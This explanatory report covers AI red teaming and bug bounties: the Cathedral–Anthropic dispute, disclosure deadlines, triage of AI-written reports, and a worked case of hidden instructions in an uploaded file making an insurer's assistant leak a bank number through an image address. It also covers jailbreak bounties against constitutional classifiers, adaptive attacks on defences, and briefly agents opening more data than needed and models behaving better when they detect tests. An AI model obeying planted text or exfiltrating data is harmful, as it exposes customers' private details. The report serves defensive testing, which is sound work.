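
In October 2026 Anthropic accused researchers at Cathedral of breaking its bug-bounty rules. Cathedral is a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through other companies' business software rather than through Claude. The agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

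The fullest account of the dispute is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic said Cathedral had not fully followed the programme's rules, had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems, and had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. It confirmed that the researchers reached some business contacts and basic account records, but said they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude or the company's AI code or model weights.

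Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. It said it had reported the findings through Anthropic's programme and told the software suppliers, whose names it withheld for security reasons. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

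Cathedral and Anthropic also give different accounts of how hard the break-in was. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. The accounts could both be accurate if Cathedral's figure of 12 hours leaves out the failed attempts. Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

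Stamos's verdict is about the flaw, not Cathedral's conduct. Under Anthropic's published rules, hackers must not read communications or other data except by accident, and must not tell anyone else about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing. Salaries, transcripts and Slack messages seem to be more than was needed to prove access, which favours Anthropic's side. But in its public complaint, Anthropic does not say which rule it thinks Cathedral broke. A complete log of what the agents opened would be better evidence than either company's description.

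Each company also had a reason to present the episode in its own way. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, while Anthropic was weeks from its stock market debut.

It is unclear whether Cathedral attacked a supplier's own servers, because neither the suppliers nor the flaws are public. Anthropic had no power to permit such an attack. The insurer should require anyone who tests with agents to build the stopping rule into the software, because an agent may open thousands of files before its operator reads the first alert. The agent should halt when it finds real data, and its operator should hand over the full log with the report.

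### What AI companies tell outsiders

Many AI companies have no rules for a tester to follow. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36 per cent) had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI.

The researchers sorted the companies into 46 that clarified which AI reports they accept, 115 that had a policy but did not mention AI reports, and 103 that either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel. If the last group includes all 96 companies without a channel, only about seven had a channel but rejected AI reports, so companies far more often fail to address AI reports than refuse them.

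Companies that address AI flaws are fairly receptive to reports of leaks. Their policies most consistently accept reports of flaws in data access and authorisation. Model extraction was in scope 90 per cent of the time and prompt injection 71 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for jailbreaks and 17 per cent for hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. These percentages describe 48 companies at most. The sample also leaves out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, such as the insurer, and they may well be less prepared.

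Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents. Most incidents concerned harmful content, whereas companies and academic researchers paid more attention to technical flaws. The incident database may undercount leaks, because it relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, who can notice an offensive reply much more easily than a stolen file.

A tester who finds one reporting channel may still need others. Planted text that hijacks the insurer's assistant might also work on other assistants built on the same model, so the model's developer and the other assistants' owners would want to know. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only three systems accepted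 anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

Longpre and colleagues built a single open-source form to replace this repeated work. It has six required fields and further questions that appear depending on the first answers. The software then produces a standard report that the tester can send to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once, or download and send privately.

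Sharing can speed up repairs when one flaw affects many products, but each extra recipient could leak an unrepaired flaw. A tester should share the method and the affected model with other companies, but leave out the insurer's files and anything about Mrs Shah. The survey makes a good case that reporting is needlessly laborious. Whether a shared form speeds up repairs will depend on how many companies act on the reports they receive.

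### How long to keep a flaw secret

Owners ask testers to keep a flaw secret while it is being repaired so that attackers do not learn of it first. Meanwhile, customers keep using a product that the owner and tester know is unsafe. Disclosure deadlines are a compromise between these two risks.

AI is making long disclosure deadlines harder to defend. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time the company will wait before publishing flaws it finds in other people's software. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the wait falls from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that models can now help write repairs, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If, for example, there is a 20 per cent chance each month that someone else discovers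 a flaw, the chance over 90 days is about 49 per cent.

Anthropic will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, but still allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Once a fix is available, it will wait another 30 days before publishing the full technical details. Anthropic acknowledges that some serious flaws have passed its existing 90-day limit without publication, and it is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

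Hackers who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems get less certainty, because the policy itself sets no deadline for giving them the written confirmation they need, though it refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. The argument about rediscovery applies equally to Anthropic's software, so the company should accept a deadline too.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that AI flaws with no known repair may need longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more parties. A deadline is less useful for those flaws, because the maker has no patch to hurry out and publishing the attack would help criminals immediately. But users can often protect themselves without a patch, for instance by disconnecting the assistant's email tool, so the maker can warn them early and withhold the wording of the attack. Anthropic, Google and GitHub could have warned users this way about the coding agents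 that leaked keys to Guan, but none of them published a security advisory.

Researchers at the firm Alt Security took a similar approach to flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. They publicly identified five flaws that now have fixes. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm had privately disclosed dozens more, many of which had not yet been fixed. Publishing only the number of these other flaws gives attackers little help and gives companies a reason to limit what they connect. But companies cannot tell from the number whether their own software is affected, so the firm will eventually have to identify the rest.

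People whose data has leaked should not have to wait for any of this. If the insurer's logs show that a stranger obtained Mrs Shah's bank details before the tester found the fault, she needs to know at once so that she can watch her account. The insurer can tell her what was taken without explaining how the stranger got it.

### Legal duties to test

The EU AI Act requires a small group of developers to do adversarial testing. Article 55, which took effect in August 2025, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce large-scale risks. The article does not require a bug bounty.

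An insurer that only rents a model does not take on the developer's duty under Article 55. The developer could test thoroughly whether the model helps people with weapons, and comply with Article 55, while the insurer's assistant showed customers each other's claims. Longpre and colleagues also cite Article 73 as part of a move towards mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but it concerns serious incidents after they happen.

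Data protection law is more relevant to the insurer. Article 32 of the EU and UK General Data Protection Regulations requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether they work. It does not mention red teams or AI, but an insurer whose assistant can access thousands of medical files would find it hard to justify never having tried to make it reveal one. The insurer should also keep dated records of what it tested, found and repaired.

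## Checking, rating and fixing a reported leak

A hacker in the insurer's invited programme submits a report. In the test copy, she uploaded a repair estimate containing hidden instructions, then logged in as a claims handler and asked for a summary. A few seconds later, her own server received a request for an image at a web address that contained an eight-digit bank account number. She says the number belongs to Mrs Shah, the fictional customer whose record the team planted, and that the attack worked in six of ten attempts.

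### Is the secret real?

A program first compares the number with the team's list of planted values. An invented eight-digit number has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching Mrs Shah's, so a match practically rules out invention, and nobody has to judge how convincing the report sounds. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, an AI testing tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and topped HackerOne's US leaderboard. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits its success to checking findings with deterministic tests instead of a language model's judgement.

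A match does not show how the hacker got the number, so staff use the time and account in her report to find the session in the server logs. They should see the estimate enter the model's input, the model request Mrs Shah's claim, the database tool return it, and the model write the image address. If the hacker typed the number in first, the model only repeated it. If there is no such session, the hacker may have given the wrong time or made the report up.

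The tester might also have found the number elsewhere, such as in another tester's online post. The insurer should replace its planted values after every confirmed leak, so that nobody can submit an old value as a new discovery. To check whether a real secret was already available, staff search the company's website, its published documents and earlier reports. *Agents vs. agents*, by the software company Elastic, says that a significant share of the reports Elastic rejects "reveal" source code it has already published.

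If the number matches no planted value or customer record, and no tool returned it, the model probably hallucinated it. An insurer that fine-tuned its model should also search the letters used for training.

Elastic then asks who the realistic attacker is, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs unusual settings. A claims handler who asks for Mrs Shah's account number and gets it has not found a leak, because handlers are allowed to open her file. The hacker's report passes this check because the number reached a server outside the company. In a real attack, a fraudster would upload the estimate and an unsuspecting handler would ask for the summary.

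The insurer should accept the report, although some owners would still reject it. GitHub, for example, considers planted text the user's responsibility if the user chose to give that content to an AI tool. That is reasonable for programmers who decide which code to download, but claims handlers have to open strangers' attachments as part of their job.

### How often does the attack work?

OpenAI pays for a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. Six successes in ten attempts seem to meet that standard, but ten attempts are too few to be sure that the attack's true success rate is at least half.

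A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes in n independent attempts is:

P(k successes) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The lower end of the interval is about 26 per cent, the success rate at which ten tries would produce six or more successes only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is about 88 per cent, the rate at which ten tries would produce six or fewer successes only 2.5 per cent of the time. The hacker's result is therefore consistent with either an attack that works about one time in four or one that works nearly nine times in ten.

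| Attempts | Successes | 95 per cent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 | 18 | 41% to 77% |
| 100 | 60 | 49.7% to 69.7% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

Sixty successes in 100 attempts are not quite enough to rule out a true success rate below half, but 120 in 200 are. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many attempts, so it would take thousands to show that an attack with a true rate of 52 per cent succeeds more than half the time.

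The checker should set the number of attempts in advance, because stopping once the number of successes looks high enough makes an attack seem more reliable than it is. Each attempt needs a new session with the same model version and settings. The total should exclude the hacker's own ten attempts, since she may have reported her best run.

The insurer can accept this report without meeting OpenAI's threshold, because one success in the logs proves that planted text can get Mrs Shah's details out. The success rate mainly affects how urgent the repair is. Much of the route is ordinary software, which an engineer can check with a single request to the database tool. Only the model's response to the hidden text needs 200 attempts, which a program can run overnight.

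### How serious is the leak?

Many owners rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which Elastic uses, the score depends on the answers to eight questions. Four concern the attack: where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw. The last three are how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

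The hacker's attack works over the internet, but a fraudster would need a customer account and a handler who asks for a summary. If the loss of confidentiality is high and the damage does not spread to another component, the score is 5.7, which is medium. If the report wrongly said the attack needed neither the account nor the handler, the score would be 7.5, which is high.

Elastic lists three common mistakes: underestimating the access an attacker needs, wrongly deciding that the damage spreads, and scoring the worst theoretical harm instead of the realistic one. Elastic uses an AI model to score each flaw, then runs a separate AI review that scores the flaw again before it is given the first score. The insurer could do the same with two employees.

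CVSS suits AI products poorly in some respects. It rates the difficulty of an attack only as low or high, so an attack that works 60 per cent of the time can get the same score as one that works 2 per cent of the time. It can rate the loss of confidentiality as high whether a leak exposes one customer's bank details or a million customers'. A chatbot that gives instructions for making a poison may score zero, because it harms nobody's data or systems. Owners can adjust the score for how much confidentiality matters to them, but the score still leaves out the success rate. The insurer should record the success rate and the number of people exposed next to the score.

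0DIN also considers how reproducible an attack is and how widely it affects AI systems in use. Its bounties correspond to four tiers, from low to severe, with system prompts rated medium, retrieved documents and other sensitive context high, and leaks between customers severe. The insurer might rate its own leaks like this:

| Leak | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working payment key | Critical | Whoever holds it can send money without using the assistant, until the insurer cancels it |
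| One customer's record | High, or critical if the fault exposes every customer | The insurer cannot take back medical or bank details once a stranger has read them |
| System prompt | Low, or medium if it includes the settlement limit | Instructions about tone are harmless, but the limit could raise the cost of many claims |

The key ranks first because a thief could immediately use it to take money from the whole company. 0DIN's tiers might rank the leak between customers above the key, since such a leak is severe and a key in the model's input would probably count as sensitive context. That order would be right for a minor key, such as one used only to look up the weather for storm claims, because it matters less than one person's medical history. The insurer should therefore rate each key by what a thief could do with it.

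Some flaws also get a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns one to an important, exploitable flaw in software it distributes, but not to a flaw on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. This makes sense if the purpose is to tell people what to update, since users have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs a server. But a serious leak from a hosted assistant may therefore never appear in the catalogue. Microsoft, however, gave EchoLeak an identifier even though customers did not have to do anything.

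Under OpenAI's approach, the hacker's report would not get an identifier, because the insurer runs the assistant on its own servers. But if a supplier also sells the faulty database tool to other insurers, the supplier should request an identifier so that those insurers know to update their copies.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer takes 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report, so checking them all would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Lee writes in *Navigating the AI Wave*, an article for HackerOne, that reports across the industry more than doubled after new AI models came out in February. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms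 battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

HackerOne's own figures, published through Business Wire, are less discouraging. Submissions rose by 76 per cent in a year, while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25 per cent. Confirmed reports therefore increased about as fast as unconfirmed ones.

Daniel Stenberg leads the project that maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports the project received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He ended the bounty at the start of February 2026 and reopened reporting through HackerOne in March, without payment. By April, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the team was confirming about 15 or 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

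Handling reports remained a lot of work even as their quality improved. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that curl was receiving more than one report a day and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. By the autumn, he wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared and that the problem was now the number of accurate ones.

Google, by contrast, was receiving a growing number of automated submissions to its open-source bounty, and the "vast majority" were invalid, so on 1 October it stopped accepting most reports until 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). That bounty paid between $100 and $31,337, while curl no longer paid anything. Ending payments may have discouraged speculative reports to curl. But AI models also improved at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from curl's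 figures how much of the change came from ending the bounty.

An accurate report can still be unimportant. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Yet a researcher using the same scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which a programme that rejected every AI-assisted report would have missed. Bugcrowd opposes banning AI-assisted reports, partly because detectors of AI-written text wrongly flag too many reports.

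### How programmes changed, and what it means for honest testers

GitHub lets hackers use AI tools but now requires a working demonstration of the harm, and it rewards minor improvements with branded merchandise instead of money. Since 27 July, GitHub (2026) has paid $5,000 for a high-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one in its public programme. In its invited programme, it pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. Hackers can qualify for the invited programme with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers to the public programme may send up to four reports while they establish a record.

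Google warned in March about invented bugs and trivial findings (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). It also began to demand stronger proof, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Reports about Google's AI products go to a separate programme, which the October pause did not close.

Google also changed its rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser. SecurityWeek reported that the new rules might lower individual payments, although Google expected to pay more in total than its record $17.1 million in 2025. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October Google quadrupled the basic rewards for memory-safety flaws, which let an attacker misuse a program's memory. Cutting rewards to discourage weak reports may also discourage the difficult ones that a programme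 wants.

Established hackers can do well under these changes. Sprague told Zorz in an interview that 68 per cent of surveyed researchers say AI has pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties. She expects routine findings to earn less. Newcomers have a harder time because GitHub limits their reports and pays them less, and HackerOne considers a researcher's record when deciding which reports to review first.

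The insurer can filter leak reports better by their evidence than by the sender's track record, because a customer who notices someone else's address in a reply may never have reported a flaw before. It can ask for the leaked value, the time and the account used. A program can then compare the value with the planted ones and find the session in the logs.

That program should not tell people immediately whether a value is correct. If it did, someone could find the settlement limit by submitting every four-digit number. The insurer should limit the number of guesses and pay only after it has confirmed the leak in the logs.

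AI can help with the remaining work. Elastic's system assesses a typical report for about $2, and it agreed with the staff's decisions on 85 per cent of 764 past reports. The system rejects about 70 per cent of reports at the first stage. If staff reject a similar share, a program that rejected every report would agree with them about 70 per cent of the time, which makes the 85 per cent less impressive than it sounds. In tests on a sample of 300 reports, staff had turned down about a third of the reports that the tuned system would have accepted. Elastic still has a person make every final decision.

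The hacker's report also contains an attack on any AI that reads it, because she attached the estimate with the hidden instructions. To guard against this risk, Elastic keeps its HackerOne key away from the model that reads reports. The model can only save its conclusions, which separate software posts as an internal comment for staff. If Elastic needs to repeat an attack, it does so on another temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. The insurer should likewise open the estimate only in its test copy.

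### Repairing the fault

HackerOne says security leaders take an average of 30 hours to validate a critical finding, which is a long time to leave customers exposed. While the insurer checks the rest of the report, it can block outside images on the staff page within minutes or turn off summaries of attachments, though the quickest repair is rarely the strongest.

The strongest long-term fix is to keep the secret out of the data the model receives. A claims handler does not need a claimant's account number to summarise a claim, so engineers can keep the number in the payment service only. Hidden text then cannot make the model reveal it. Engineers cannot remove every sensitive detail, because a summary of an injury claim has to mention the injury.

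Engineers next enforce permissions outside the model. They limit the database tool to the claim being summarised, and apply the same rule to the document search, saved answers and other tools.

Blocking the route that data leaked through is a weaker fix, because an attacker who can no longer send the data out through an image may still be able to send it by email. Elastic routes all outgoing web traffic from its temporary machines through one checkpoint, which is easier to control than a separate rule for each tool.

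An output filter is weaker still, because it can miss a disguised account number. Retraining ranks last because even if it cut the attack's success rate from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, a fraudster could try again. An insurer that rents its model also has to wait for the developer to retrain it. Filters and retraining are still useful as extra protection once the stronger repairs are in place.

If the hacker had found the payment key, deleting it from the prompt would not be enough, because copies might remain in logs or with an attacker. The insurer should create a new key, switch the payment service to it and cancel the old one. If someone is already misusing the old key, the insurer should cancel it first, even if that stops payments for a few hours. Staff should then check every payment made with the old key since it was first exposed, possibly months before the report arrived.

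Mrs Shah is fictional, but real customers may need a warning because the live product may have had the same fault. Staff should search its logs, back to the day the fault first appeared, for summaries in which the assistant requested a different customer's claim and for images requested from unfamiliar sites. The insurer should tell anyone whose details leaked what the attacker took, when, and what to do, such as asking the bank to watch the account. If the insurer has deleted the older logs, it may have to warn everyone whose record the attacker could have reached.

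### Repeating the attack

The team reruns the test behind the hacker's estimate on the old version to confirm that the test still works, then runs it on the repaired version. An engineer also sends the forbidden request straight to the database tool, which should refuse it whether or not the model still follows the hidden text.

The team should then try other wordings, file types and tools. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, people use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. The insurer should do the same before it describes the flaw publicly. It could also pay the hacker to attack the fixed version, since she already understands the flaw.

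The team then adds the estimate to the attacks it reruns after every update, with a new canary in Mrs Shah's record. A new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored. The team should keep measuring how often the model follows them even if the database tool blocks every request, because a rise from 5 per cent to 60 per cent would mean that the insurer depends much more on that one permission check.

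## How much a test result proves

If the insurer's team makes 300 attempts on the repaired assistant and Mrs Shah's details never leak, that is good evidence that the repair helped. But even if an attack worked an average of once in 200 attempts, the team would see no leak in 300 attempts more than a fifth of the time.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

If every attempt has the same chance, p, of causing a leak, and no attempt affects another, the chance that n attempts all fail is:

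P(no leaks) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, 300 attempts will all fail about 4.9 per cent of the time. A higher success rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so if all 300 attempts fail, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

| True leak rate | Chance that 300 attempts find nothing | Attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one leak |
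|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | About 300,000 |

OpenAI reported a failure rate of about 0.05 per cent for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a team would need about 6,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind, and disagrees with some critics' conclusion that such results are nearly worthless. Suppose an insurer is unsure whether the leak rate is 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. If 520 attempts find no leaks, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the factor is only about 1.3. A test of ordinary size can therefore largely rule out a common leak but provides very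 little evidence about a rare one.

A single successful attack is also limited evidence, because finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but testers often write a few attacks and then reword them. If the 300 attempts are 12 ideas in 25 wordings each, a model that resists one wording of an idea will probably resist many of the others. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per idea and ρ (rho) measures how closely their results agree. With 25 wordings and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit on the leak rate rises from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent.

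The limit also applies only to the kind of attack the team tried. Bing Chat refused to reveal its prompt in English and then revealed it in Japanese, so no number of failed attempts in English would have shown that the prompt was safe.

Real attackers violate the assumption even more because they learn from each failure. For example, the success rate of random guesses at the settlement limit doesn't predict how well a claimant can do by haggling, because each answer narrows the range for the next demand.

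Kaur therefore counts an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, as having made one attempt. If ten experts work separately for a week and all fail, the insurer has ten attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 26 per cent of similar experts might still succeed.

A skilled attempt gives far more evidence than a single prompt, though, provided the expert would probably have found any leak. Suppose a team of experts succeeds against nine in ten unsafe assistants and one in ten acceptably safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the assistant is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 attempts, all without a harmful result, to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the team also succeeds against 85 per cent of the safe assistants, its failure reduces the odds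 by only a third.

The insurer can estimate how often the testers find a leak that exists by giving them a copy of the product with a leak planted in it. If they miss the planted leak, their clean report is weak evidence that the real product has no leaks. The check can still mislead if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

### Anthropic's invited bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has published unusually full results from two attempts to break its "constitutional classifiers". These are separate models that check questions and answers and block dangerous information about weapons.

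| | Invited bounty | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours over a week |
| Goal | One jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One jailbreak for eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one resubmission, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader |
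| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 in total | $55,000 among four winners |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

In the bounty, an answer passed if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that none of the 113 submissions passed on all ten questions. When they required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no submission passed on more than five. The "3,000 hours" is a cautious estimate based on usage logs and participants' own reports. The central estimate was 4,720 hours.

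The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and few companies could sell an assistant that refused so many requests. The bounty therefore supported the claim that classifiers can make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, but it did not show that a usable product had resisted them.

One submission appeared to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. A product's owner should count it, because the attacker receives the text either way.

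Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, describes the public challenge. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If the challenge had ended two days earlier, Anthropic could have reported another clean result. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the winners as four teams and says that one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two combined several jailbreaks.

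The two groups spent roughly similar amounts of time, so effort alone does not explain the different outcomes. The challenge had faster feedback, different questions and different participants. Its defence was probably less restrictive too, since by then Anthropic had built a chemical-weapons version that increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The prizes, which Anthropic announced on the third day, may also have mattered. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell which of them caused the different outcomes.

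Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a would-be weapon maker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the defence unchanged all week, whereas normally it could investigate suspicious users and block the methods they found. The feedback argument is weaker for leaks, because a thief can check a stolen payment key in seconds.

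The challenge proved that outsiders could find a universal jailbreak for that version within a week, but it did not show how many others existed. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* says people found one universal jailbreak in the first generation, while the paper says they found none. Both statements are accurate, but they describe different tests, so a reader who saw only one would be misled.

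Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The bounty did pay for partial success, but the headline result did not include it. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need detailed, reliable answers at nearly every step of making a weapon. An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps has about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all ten. This reasoning does not help the insurer, because a fraudster can use one customer's bank details without obtaining anyone else's.

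### What later tests found

Anthropic (2025) opened another invited bounty that May, offering up to $25,000 for breaking an updated defence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then moved the testers to Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the defence and classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions.

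| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The two-stage version is the clearest example of why a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Nobody in the bounty found one for this version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

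The production version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks and had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but there were too few of these jailbreaks to rank the versions with confidence. If the production version were as weak as the oldest one, and the two versions' combined 14 high-risk jailbreaks were spread at random over the queries, the production version would still have one or none about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence that the defence became more practical is much stronger. The production version refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, compared with 44 per cent for the prototype.

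UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since reported an automated attack that it believes is the first to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The hours people have spent attacking a defence are therefore a poor guide to how long it will last, because a new tool can do work that is too slow to do by hand.

The meaning of "universal" mattered again in June 2026, when the US government ordered access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to be suspended after a jailbreak. Willison notes that Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and maintained that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. The government evidently thought a narrow one was serious enough to act on. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned with a classifier that blocks the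 technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That is a large improvement, but only against one known technique. If 1 per cent of attempts still worked, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a published collection of old attacks, which may resemble the ones they used to build it.

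*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, used plenty of computing power, and adjusted the attacks based on the results. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

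Two defences that relied on extra instructions to the model let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but over 95 per cent of the adapted ones. For a model that its developers had trained to resist planted text, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. One of the four filters did somewhat better, but the attacks succeeded against it 71 per cent of the time. Against another defence, the attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attackers did not know how it worked and 95 per cent when they did. A test that keeps the design secret from the testers may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

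People also did better than software. On a selected set of tasks and defences, more than 500 people in an online contest collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the people because it pools their efforts. AI attackers have also improved since 2025.

Some of these defences may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could win, not how much effort the attack would take, and they accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. An insurer facing thousands of casual hagglers can benefit from combining several defences, as the Gandalf game did, but it shouldn't rely on them to protect a payment key. The researchers say that even a good test result can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that it counts only if the testers tried hard to break it.

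### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six public accounts of red teaming, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude, and surveys 104 research papers. It concludes that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

One complaint is that companies often gave testers vague goals, asking them to look for "harmful" behaviour in general in the hope that they would explore widely. Testers with little time instead kept using whatever quickly produced bad outputs, and may not have looked for harder problems. Research had a similar bias. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would condemn, such as leaks of private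 data.

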